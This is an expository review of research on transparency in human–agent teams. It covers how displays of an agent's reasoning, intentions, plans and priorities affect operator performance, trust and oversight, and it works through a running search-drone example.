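*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared displays showing level 1 information, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels including uncertainty. Each student used each display for eight missions. In three of the eight, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, so students had to notice when what they knew ruled out the agent's recommendation.

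Operators accepted good plans and rejected bad ones most accurately with the fullest display. Their response times and workload did not increase, and their trust and usability ratings rose.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up to that experiment which separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. Performance was again best with the most information, and workload again did not rise, but this time people took longer to respond. The researchers also moved much of the information from the map to a separate panel with text and sliding bars. This change in layout makes it hard to say why people responded more slowly in only one of the two experiments.

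The two experiments also gave conflicting results on whether people liked the extra information. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review of the first five studies of this kind, notes that usability ratings rose when the agent showed its reasoning and uncertainty in Mercado's experiment, but fell when it showed uncertainty in Stowers's. Bhaskara concluded that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding more information beyond that could make performance worse.

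The clearest case of harm comes from RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. Wright and colleagues tried three kinds of message. One announced only the change of route, one gave a reason such as dense fog ahead, and one gave both the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. In their first experiment, participants had no information of their own about the new route. Giving the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices, but when the message also gave the age of the information, they did about as badly as with no reason. It was unclear how they should interpret "1 hour", since the fog might have cleared or thickened in that time.

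Participants also reported more trust in RoboLeader in the two conditions where they made worse decisions. This is a good reason not to count higher trust ratings as a benefit of transparency, though researchers often do.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the effect of RoboLeader's reasons depended on the person. When it gave reasons, people who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others. But the reasons did not clearly help anyone, and they seemed to harm people more prone to complacency. "Dense fog ahead" probably helped in the first experiment because it described the road. In the second, participants had that information from another source, so the agent's reasons probably added less.

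### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024) looked separately at whether people accept good advice and whether they reject bad advice. In each of 200 missions, 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles. A program called the Recommender advised them which to choose and was right 75% of the time. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, each with a given weight, and on conditions such as rain along the route.

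The low-transparency display showed how the Recommender weighed the three criteria. The high-transparency display added bar graphs of its calculations, with symbols for the conditions they included, and marked the vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion. A careful reader could catch mistakes by comparing the graphs with the map. If the Recommender had left rain out of its calculations, for instance, the map showed a rain symbol on the route but the graph had none above the bar.

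High transparency had a large effect on the hit rate, the proportion of correct recommendations that participants accepted (partial η² = 0.34, where 0.14 conventionally counts as large). Participants also decided faster, reported less workload, and gave higher ratings for trust and usability. But they were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations, even though the screen showed the evidence of each error.

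The summary statistics can hide this. Researchers often use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad (*d*′) from a general tendency to accept or reject it (*c*). If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the proportion of wrong recommendations that people accept, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A negative *c* means a bias towards accepting.

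In an invented case, 75 of 100 recommendations are right. A better display raises the share of right recommendations that the person accepts (*H*) from 80% to 88%, while the share of wrong ones accepted (*F*) stays at 40%. Sensitivity (*d*′) rises from 1.10 to 1.43, which looks like better discrimination, and bias (*c*) moves from −0.29 to −0.46, further towards agreeing. The person makes 81 correct decisions instead of 75, but still accepts ten of the 25 wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern of higher sensitivity and more bias towards agreeing.

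The value of such a display to a coordinator depends on which mistakes do more harm. If rejecting a good route wastes a minute but accepting a bad one traps a crew, six extra correct acceptances may help very little.

About half the students also saw the Recommender's confidence. The experimenters taught them that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Seeing the confidence did not help overall. When it was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt students to study the graphs more closely, making the fuller display more valuable, but they found no sign of this.

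This is partly because, in a choice between two vehicles, following advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than rejecting it, unless the person finds a specific fault in it. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information helped pilots deal with icing. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was a sensible rule. Similarly, a confidence figure can change the coordinator's choice of stairwell only if it crosses her break-even point of about 83%.

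Another attempt to get people to check more carefully also failed. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used a similar task. Whenever their trust was inappropriate, some participants received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display. Higher transparency again improved accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability, but the feedback did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of transparency.

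Knowing in advance that an adviser is unreliable may work better. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which participants learned the adviser's reliability before each block of missions. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew that reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. People may check the calculations only if they expect an error. If so, they are most likely to miss a reliable adviser's rare mistakes. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that more transparency led people to accept more wrong advice.

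### Navigators, pilots and reactor crews

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Navigators do similar work for a living, so they might use a display differently from students who learned the task that morning. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Tatasciore and colleagues count the experiment among those that support transparency.

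Unlike many laboratory displays, the navigators' display was designed with its users. The researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they needed, then developed the interface in workshops with five. This choice of information may have contributed as much to the good result as the amount shown.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They tested 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each aviator did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, following radio instructions, tracking a target with a joystick and managing fuel. Software estimated the aviator's workload and could take over a job when the workload became too high.

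In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would intervene. Aviators could also use the panel to adjust some of the software's decision rules. In the opaque condition, aviators saw only the automation switches. The researchers also varied whether the software took over by itself or suggested a takeover that the aviator could decline. Every aviator completed a ten-minute session under each of the four combinations.

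The report concludes that the transparent display raised workload and lowered situation awareness, and it recommends opaque displays as the default in operations. Its own averages mostly point the other way:

| Measure | Forced takeover, opaque | Forced takeover, transparent | Voluntary takeover, opaque | Voluntary takeover, transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
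| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 63.8 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Forecasting questions (higher is better) | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Comprehension questions (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Self-rated workload out of 100 (lower is better) | 61.1 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 |

With the panel, pilots managed their tasks more efficiently, responded better to the lights and answered forecasting questions far better. All three improvements were statistically significant. But their comprehension was significantly worse, mostly when the software took over without requesting permission. Self-rated workload did not differ significantly.

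The mismatch between the table and the conclusion may come from the analysis. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of several scores and then combined ten workload measures into seven components. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so a difference between two displays does not by itself show which is better. The conclusion may also be right and the table wrong. Until the researchers clear this up, the study is poor evidence for hiding information from pilots.

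The strongest evidence against a general rule that transparency improves performance comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-plant simulator. In two of them, crews performed better when displays showed what individual automated components were doing, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. In the other experiment, an agent carried out operating procedures for the crews and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the crews did not show the same benefits.

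That failure matters because the SAT model is meant for agents of the second kind, which choose and carry out actions. The difference may arise because the state of a valve controller directly affects the crew's next step, whereas an agent working through a procedure gives them another process to follow. Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 simulator experiment in which such information overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. However, the researchers changed both the automation and the displays between experiments, so it is unclear which change caused the difference.

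Skraaning and colleagues think some automated functions need not be visible. They see little reason for a car's electronic stability control to start telling the driver how it corrects a skid. But the 737 MAX accidents show the danger of hiding a function from pilots who have to respond if it fails.

### Why the reviews disagree

In a review included in the thesis on ship navigation, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir examined 17 experiments. They found a trend in favour of transparency, with promising effects on situation awareness and performance and no added workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) covered 81 studies, and Tatasciore and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that transparency can improve the use of automation without slowing people down.

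Rajabiyazdi is far more doubtful. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, part of a 2023 doctoral project, found 46 experiments that met its criteria, 30 of which measured task performance. Only ten went into the main analysis, and from these Rajabiyazdi could not conclude, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies.

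The reviews disagree partly because they compared different studies. Rajabiyazdi accepted only randomised controlled trials in which people faced uncertainty and had something at stake. The ten-study analysis then looked at displays that differed by a single type of information, such as the same display with and without the agent's reasoning. An experiment like Tatasciore's, where the fuller display added both reasoning and forecasts, would belong in another comparison. Rajabiyazdi complains that Sargent and colleagues did not specify their basis for comparing studies. A larger set of studies gives more statistical power, but if their displays have little in common, the average may not describe any of them.

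Nor does Rajabiyazdi's result show that transparency has no effect. The analysis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from one setting to another. Such a model can answer two separate questions: what the average effect is, and what effect a designer should expect in a new system. If the estimated average is *m*, with standard error *SE*, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, then the range for a new system is roughly

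*m* ± *t* × √(τ² + *SE*²),

where *t* depends on the number of studies. Suppose ten studies gave an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, with *SE* = 0.15 and τ = 0.40. (These numbers are invented.) The usual 95% interval for the average would run from about 0.01 to 0.59, just above zero. The range for a new system would run from about −0.69 to 1.29. Transparency would help on average, and the next display could still do considerable harm.

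The reviews also cover different outcomes. Van de Merwe and colleagues looked at situation awareness, workload and performance, while Rajabiyazdi had completed the analysis only for task performance. Findings on performance also depend on the measure used. In Tatasciore's experiment, there was a large benefit to the hit rate but none to the rejection of wrong advice. The agent's reliability also affects what an overall accuracy score measures. If the agent is right 75% of the time, three quarters of the score comes from accepting its advice.

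Reviewers can describe even the same paper differently. Tatasciore and colleagues list the nuclear research among studies with expert participants that have generally supported transparency. Two of its three experiments did support transparency, but the third, the only one about an agent, did not.

This evidence does not show how far publication bias has inflated the favourable results. If researchers do not publish experiments that find no clear effect, any average of the published ones will be too high. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the individual studies, and had to leave out some papers that reported too little data. The doubts about transparency are therefore provisional too.

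Displays also differ in how much of the operator's task they do. For each criterion, Tatasciore's high-transparency display put a green border around the bar of the vehicle that the Recommender rated better. A student could use the borders and the weights to reach a correct answer without checking the calculations when the Recommender was right, but the borders could mark the wrong vehicle when it was wrong. This would explain why the experiment found quicker decisions, less effort and more correct acceptances, but no improvement in catching errors.

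A display can also explain an agent's conclusion without making it easier to check. In an experiment by Rajabiyazdi, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts in a hydraulic system with help from a machine-learning program. The display showed how much weight the program gave to each measurement, the rules it had applied, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that presenting this rationale improved reliance, trust, success at the task or workload. A student who can read that the program relied on a certain pressure threshold may still not know whether the threshold is a good one.

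Mercado's students were better placed to spot the agent's mistakes, because these came from facts that the agent had not considered but the students could. Seeing the agent's reasons helped them recognise which facts it had missed. The coordinator is in the same position when the drone reports that it is avoiding a hot corridor and she knows that a crew has just cooled it.

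## Intentions and how an agent shows what it will do next

A coordinator can read on a display where the drone is going, but a firefighter in the corridor must judge from its movements alone whether it is about to enter the room he is heading for.

An agent's intention covers its goal, its plan and its next action, which is the first step of that plan. The drone's goal may be to find out whether anyone is on the third floor. Its plan may be to take the near stairwell, search the rooms clockwise and report from the landing, and its next action may be a left turn. Someone who knows one of these can still be wrong about the others. The firefighter who sees the left turn can't tell whether the drone is starting a search or leaving by a window. The coordinator may know the goal but not the plan, and send a crew up the stairwell that the drone needs.

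### Predictable, legible and explicable behaviour

Behaviour is predictable if an observer who knows the agent's goal would expect it. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the behaviour. It is explicable if it fits the observer's mental model of the agent, including its knowledge, abilities and goals.

Roboticists had often assumed that a robot moving in the expected way would also make its goal clear. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that these two properties often conflict, because predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer infer the goal. In a fuller account, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare this with handwriting. A person's friends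 would expect to find the usual scrawl in that person's diary, which is predictable but hard to read, whereas writing clearly enough for a stranger takes more effort and looks different.

Behaviour can also be legible without being explicable. The firefighter may see at once that the drone is heading for the far stairs but not understand why, since he believes the near ones are open.

Researchers don't all use "predictable" in the same way. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021), a survey of research on human-AI teams, uses it to describe how well an observer can foresee the completion of a task from the agent's current action. The observer may not have been told the goal, so a plan could count as predictable in one paper and not in another.

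### Inferring a goal from part of a path

The 2013 model assumes that the observer expects the agent to be efficient. Cheap routes to a goal are likely, and costly ones become exponentially less likely. The cost can be distance, time or anything else the observer thinks the agent is trying to save. After seeing part of a path, the observer's belief in a goal *G* is

belief in *G* ∝ prior for *G* × exp(−[cost so far + best remaining cost to *G*]) / exp(−[best cost to *G* from the start]).

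The prior is how likely the observer thought *G* was before the agent moved. The rest of the formula compares the best trip the agent could have made to *G* with a trip to *G* that includes the path already seen. If the path so far would be a long detour on the way to *G*, the observer's belief in *G* falls. The observer repeats this calculation for every possible goal and scales the results to add up to 100%.

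Suppose the drone is heading for door A. Doors A and B are each 10 units away, and the firefighter thinks the drone is equally likely to be heading for either one. Cost is the distance flown.

| After 4 units of flight | Straight at door A | Bent away from door B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left to A | 6 | 6.5 |
| Distance left to B | 7 | 8.4 |
| Detour if the goal is A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detour if the goal is B | 1 | 2.4 |
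| Weight for A | exp(0) = 1 | exp(−0.5) = 0.61 |
| Weight for B | exp(−1) = 0.37 | exp(−2.4) = 0.09 |
| Belief in A | 73% | 87% |

The bend makes the drone's route to A slightly longer, by half a unit, but it raises the firefighter's belief in the right door by 14 percentage points because the movement he has seen fits B much less well.

These percentages depend on what he believed beforehand. If he had thought B four times as likely as A, the straight path would raise his belief in A to only 40%, and the bent path to 63%. They also depend on how strictly he expects the drone to be efficient. If every unit of detour counted double, the straight path would raise his belief in A to 88%.

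To plan a legible path, the robot needs a score for the whole movement. Dragan and Srinivasa use the observer's average belief in the true goal along the path, with more weight on the early part. Their software starts from the most predictable path and adjusts it step by step to raise the score. The resulting path exaggerates the movement in a way that resembles a technique animators use, although nobody programmed the exaggeration.

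The method is awkward in some layouts. With three doors in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend to either side would suggest a neighbouring door. Near an obstacle, the legible path may pass closer to it than people expect in order to rule out the other goal, and a drone in a burning corridor may not have room for such a path.

### Tests with human observers

The researchers tested the theory on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a character reaching towards one of two objects standing close together. The character was a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. Each character made one reach that was more predictable according to the model and another that was more legible.

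To measure predictability, the researchers told some participants the goal, asked them to draw the path they expected, and had them rate how well each video matched it. To measure legibility, they asked others to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal.

On average, people rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to their expectations on a seven-point scale. The legible path scored higher on a measure in which faster correct guesses earned more points and wrong guesses earned none (6.75 against 5.73, with random guessing at about 2.5). Both differences were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation.

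HERB was an exception. People found its legible reach at least as predictable as its direct one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. (The human reach supposedly fitted the theory, but the paper prints a p-value of 0.28 for it, which would not be significant and may be a misprint.)

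This is a serious difficulty for the formula, because it depends on what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimize. People have a fair idea of how a dot or a human arm moves efficiently, but much less idea of how an unfamiliar machine does. In this respect, a search drone may be more like HERB than like the dot.

A robot can also exaggerate its motion too much. According to the formula, swinging wider and wider can sometimes keep increasing legibility, but a real observer would start to wonder whether the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how inefficient, and therefore how surprising, a path may become.

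The researchers tested seven degrees of exaggeration with the moving dot and obtained 297 usable answers. Legibility rose until the exaggeration was moderate, then levelled off. They had expected it to fall at the extreme, but it did not fall significantly, possibly because most people stopped the extreme video almost at once and never judged the middle of the path. In a follow-up, 90 people watched half of a path before answering. Those who saw the moderate path were more confident in the right goal than those who saw the extreme one, and less inclined to think the robot was going for neither object.

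These participants only watched. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also tested such motion in a physical task shared by a person and a robot. The results suggested that predictable and legible motion improved performance, made the collaboration more fluent, and raised ratings of trust and comfort.

### Explicable plans and model reconciliation

Bending a path to signal a goal doesn't help when the observer already knows the goal but thinks the plan is foolish. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) trace this problem to a difference between the agent's model of the task and the person's. A plan that is best in the agent's model may look like a mistake in the person's.

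When an agent's plan doesn't make sense to a person, the agent can choose an explicable plan, one closer to what the person expects, and accept a result that is worse by its own measure. Or it can keep its plan and correct the person's model, which Chakraborti and colleagues call model reconciliation. In that case, the agent looks for the smallest correction that makes its plan look sensible to the person.

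Suppose the coordinator thinks the near corridor takes three minutes and the far one five, but the drone chooses the far one. Its model differs from hers in three ways. A fire door has closed across the near corridor, which adds four minutes. Smoke there adds another minute. The drone's battery is lower than she thinks, but this does not affect its choice of route.

If the drone reports only the smoke, the near corridor appears to take four minutes, so the five-minute detour still looks wrong. If it reports only the fire door, the near corridor appears to take seven minutes and the detour makes sense. Reporting the fire door is therefore the smallest correction that explains the detour. The explicable alternative would be to fly down the near corridor as she expects, which takes eight minutes.

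Chakraborti and colleagues want agents to weigh the effort of explaining the best plan against the drawbacks of a worse plan that needs less explanation. If the radio is busy, the drone might do better to take a third route that is a minute slower than the best one but needs no explanation.

A small correction takes less of the coordinator's attention, but it leaves her other errors uncorrected. She still thinks the battery is fuller than it is, and may plan the next search on that basis.

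The agent also has to know what its human teammate believes before it can correct her. It can't observe her mental model directly and must infer it through repeated interaction. Chakraborti and colleagues describe acquiring such models as perhaps the hardest challenge in building a robotic teammate.

Another objection is that the agent may be wrong. Zahedi and Kambhampati note that most research on making agents interpretable assumes the agent knows more than the person. If a crew has just wedged the fire door open and the drone doesn't know, its explanation replaces a true belief with a false one. But the explanation also shows which belief the plan depends on, so a coordinator who has heard from the crew can correct the drone, as she could with the hot corridor.

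### Projected paths, announcements and other signals

Agents can also state their intentions outright. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design space with three dimensions, each with three values, for a total of 27 combinations. The first dimension is how much the agent reveals, with levels for state, reasoning and forecasts like those of the SAT model. The second is the level of the task, which can be operational (immediate actions), tactical (short sequences) or strategic (broad goals). These correspond roughly to next action, plan and goal. The third is the channel, which can be sight, hearing or touch.

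Li and colleagues illustrate the space with three examples. A delivery drone beeps as it descends in a residential area (state, operational, hearing). A factory robot makes a worker's wearable device vibrate when the robot is ready for them to start drilling together (reasoning, tactical, touch). A car projects two routes to the airport onto the road, with the time and cost of each, and the driver chooses one (forecast, strategic, sight).

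Some signals convey little about intention. The beep, for example, warns pedestrians that a drone is nearby but doesn't indicate where the drone will land.

Placing the search drone's options in the same space gives the following comparison:

| Option | What it reveals | Level of the task | Channel | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible flight path | A forecast, which the observer must infer | Next action | Sight | Costs extra travel, and works only while someone is watching |
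| Path projected on the floor | A forecast | Next action or the next stretch of the plan | Sight | Smoke or clutter can hide it |
| Spoken announcement | A forecast, with a reason if needed | Next action, plan or goal | Hearing | Noise can drown it out |
| Written plan that a person can edit | Forecasts, reasons and assumptions | Plan and goal | Sight | Takes time to read and correct |

A projected line shows the firefighter which door the drone is heading for, without the guesswork of legible motion. Li and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that projects its route. Unlike a line, a sentence can explain why the drone is avoiding the near stairs. Li and colleagues also advise against mixing levels in one signal, so "turning left" and "searching floor three" should be separate messages.

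The paper calls the task dimension "when", which is a little misleading because it mostly describes how far into the future a message refers, and only indirectly when the agent should send it. Designers can use the paper's design space to notice a neglected option, such as using touch to convey a broad goal, but not to predict whether the option will work, because the paper reports no experiment comparing the combinations.

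### Plans that people edit before the agent acts

A written plan lets the person change the agent's intention as well as learn it. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani et al., 2019) describes a ground robot that falls behind schedule on its way to watch a bridge. The operator can change the planning agent's priorities by telling it that timeliness now matters more, then review its new plan. She can also change the plan itself by proposing to send an aircraft instead, and have the agent work out the consequences.

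*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that lists its proposed steps in ordinary language before it acts. The user can edit the list directly or ask for changes in a chat. Designers of software agents call this co-planning. The designers of Magentic-UI hoped that planning first would resolve vague requests, reduce later corrections and let people watch the agent less closely while it worked. Writing the plan in plain sentences makes it easy to read but limits its flexibility.

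The largest user study here gives only weak support to such hopes. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the original plans were flawed and three were correct. The table shows how often the final result was right:

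| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Edit plan | Supervise actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
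| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. People's involvement helped when they could fix the fault. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one of them unless someone split the step. The trip plan was sound, but the agent then tended to pick an unsuitable itinerary, which people could catch only while supervising its actions.

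Editing also made good plans worse. Experts had given all three correct plans the full 5, but the plans' average ratings ranged from 4.3 to 4.8 after editing. On the alarm task, the edits led to significantly worse results. Involvement also increased people's workload.

Editing did not make people better judges of a plan either. Among participants who could see but not edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, although it never produced the right result. The study's overall measure of misplaced trust is less convincing, because it counted trust in any imperfect plan as an error. For example, most people trusted the credit-card plan, and the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without human involvement.

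The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its success rates are a poor guide to how well current agents perform. A stronger model would presumably write fewer flawed plans, so people would have fewer mistakes to find and would be more likely to make a good plan worse.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a spreadsheet program. Each of 24 people did one task with an agent that acted immediately and a similar task with one that first asked questions and proposed a plan. The tasks included drawing up a household budget and choosing a holiday.

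Only ten people changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly on the screen. But participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. With planning, they gave 44% of their requirements in reply to those questions and 14% after the agent had changed the spreadsheet. Without planning, they gave 41% only after the agent had made changes.

Planning therefore led people to make corrections earlier, as Magentic-UI's designers had hoped. They needed fewer turns to refine the result (1.4 on average instead of 2.2), but took more turns overall (5.3 instead of 3.6) and more time (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8). The finished spreadsheets were similar. Participants still preferred the planning version on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, and 14 of them praised the ability to edit or rearrange steps, though hardly anyone had used it. Their preference may be partly due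 to the planning version's longer tutorial. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which has since released the feature.

In the *Plan-Then-Execute* study, by contrast, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. They had been trained to edit plans and were offered a small bonus for good ones, and the agent had not asked them any questions beforehand. For an open-ended task such as a budget, asking a person a few questions may reveal more about what she wants than having her criticise a finished plan.

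More elaborate editing tools don't necessarily produce better plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research laboratory to repair plans shown as diagrams, in which each box was a job for one of several agents. With basic tools, people could edit single boxes or type comments on the whole plan. With a fuller set, they could also merge and split boxes or have a language model rewrite a selected part. Participants produced slightly better plans with the basic tools, though merging and splitting reduced mental effort.

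Participants thought commenting on the whole plan was risky because the model might change parts that were already right. A separate test of the model suggests that limiting a change to one part is also risky. On arithmetic problems, plans gave the right answer 84% of the time after the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% after it rewrote a selected part without seeing the rest. Showing it the full plan raised the 55% to 66%. The new part often didn't fit the unchanged steps.

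Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a tool for this second approach that lets people edit a message between agents and rerun the task. Over eight sessions, participants in its study made 24 such edits. They made instructions more specific, simplified the task or changed the plan to see whether the agents would get further.

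He, Kim and colleagues also observed that participants examined intermediate results carefully early in a session but, as they tired, accepted answers that merely looked plausible. Their trust in the model's editing help grew over the same period. Thirteen participants are too few to show how common this is, but the pattern is worrying for any system that relies on a person to approve one plan after another.

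A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for programmers, cites a deployment of an earlier system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of the generated plans. The plans may have been good, or the engineers may have only skimmed them.

*Waypoint* also cites interviews in which experienced developers said they sometimes treated the plan as a stand-in for the agent's work. They assumed the agent had followed it, so they spent less effort reviewing the code. The tool's designers propose keeping the approved plan after the work is done, with evidence of what the agent did, so that the developer can compare the two.

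## Values and how an agent shows what it puts first

An approved plan covers only foreseen situations. If a ceiling collapses halfway through the search, the drone has to make a new plan, and the coordinator can predict that plan only if she knows what the drone puts first.

Two drones can share a goal and a plan but have different values. In the first minutes of the building search, a drone that favours speed and one that favours coverage fly the same route because it serves both aims. After the ceiling falls, each drone can either search two rooms and return early or search six and return late. The drone that favours speed searches two, and the other searches six.

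Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, describe a similar problem for a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a driver who always stops for a person walking two dogs. Four rules fit the recordings equally well: stop for people and ignore dogs, stop for people with dogs, stop for people or dogs, or stop for any object, even a plastic bag. No recording shows a dog crossing alone, so the car can't tell from the data which rule is right, and if it learned the second rule, it might not stop for a dog on its own.

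### Three meanings of "values"

The two drones differ in their task priorities, meaning how much of one goal each will give up for another. Researchers represent these priorities as weights in a value function, which roboticists usually call a reward function or an objective.

Moral and social values, such as privacy, fairness and safety, concern how an agent should treat people, whether or not the task requires it. A drone could balance time against the number of rooms searched exactly as the coordinator would and still violate injured people's privacy by sending pictures of them to every screen on the site.

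Goodwill is concern for the teammate herself. A drone with goodwill would warn the coordinator that a wall above her is about to fall, even if the warning did not help the search. Goodwill matters mainly for whether people trust an agent, and much less for whether they can predict its next plan.

Researchers often blur these meanings. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the effort to make agents act in line with human values. They found that definitions varied widely, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Some papers used the term for coordinating objective functions, others for no more than a broad goal, and one for preferences among norms. The reviewers tried to exclude papers that used "values" in a sense that was not social or ethical. Yet one of the three papers they drew on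 most for human-agent teaming, by Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, describes alignment in terms of objective functions.

An experiment showing that people have learned how a robot trades speed against safety margins does not necessarily show that they have learned anything about how it treats private information.

Gombolay, in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, also separates aligning a robot's behaviour from aligning its values. A robot's behaviour is aligned if it does what the person would want given what it observes, and its values are aligned if it has correctly inferred what outcomes the person wants, and within what constraints. Before the ceiling fell, both drones behaved as the coordinator wanted, though at most one of them shared her priorities.

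### Inferring priorities from choices

An observer can work out some of an agent's priorities from what it gives up. Suppose the drone scores each plan by the minutes it saves, with weight *w*, and the rooms it covers, with weight 1 − *w*.

| Plan | Minutes saved | Rooms covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2*w* + 6(1 − *w*) |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4*w* + 1(1 − *w*) |
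| D | 2 | 5 | 2*w* + 5(1 − *w*) |

The drone first has a choice between A and B, and it takes A. Its score for A must therefore be at least as high as its score for B:

5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) ≥ 2*w* + 6(1 − *w*), so 3*w* ≥ 4(1 − *w*), so *w* ≥ 4/7.

The drone chose Plan A, which gains three minutes and gives up four rooms, so it must value a minute at least 4/3 as much as a room. This means *w*, which could have been anything from 0 to 1, must be at least about 0.57.

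The coordinator still doesn't know whether the drone would give up almost every room to save a minute. A second choice, between plans C and D, gives her an upper limit on *w*. Plan C is two minutes faster than D but covers four fewer rooms, and this time the drone chooses D. That means 4(1 − *w*) ≥ 2*w*, so *w* is at most 2/3. Together, the two choices show that *w* is between 0.57 and 0.67, so a minute is worth between 1⅓ and 2 rooms to the drone.

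She can now predict that the drone will give up three rooms to save three minutes, but won't give up five rooms to save two. She cannot predict whether it would give up five rooms to save three minutes, because that rate, 1⅔ rooms per minute, falls inside the remaining range. That would therefore be a good choice to watch next, since whichever plan the drone took would cut the range roughly in half. She would learn nothing from watching it give up one room to save three minutes, because she already knows it would.

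This reasoning assumes that she knows plan B was available. If the drone took A because its battery was too low for B, the choice is not evidence about *w*, and she would mistake a fact about the drone's state for a priority. The reasoning also assumes that the score depends only on minutes and rooms, and that the drone reliably picks the plan with the highest score.

### Teaching with chosen examples

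Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. Usually a machine does this to learn from a person. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, reversed the roles and had a simulated self-driving car choose examples from which a person could learn its objective.

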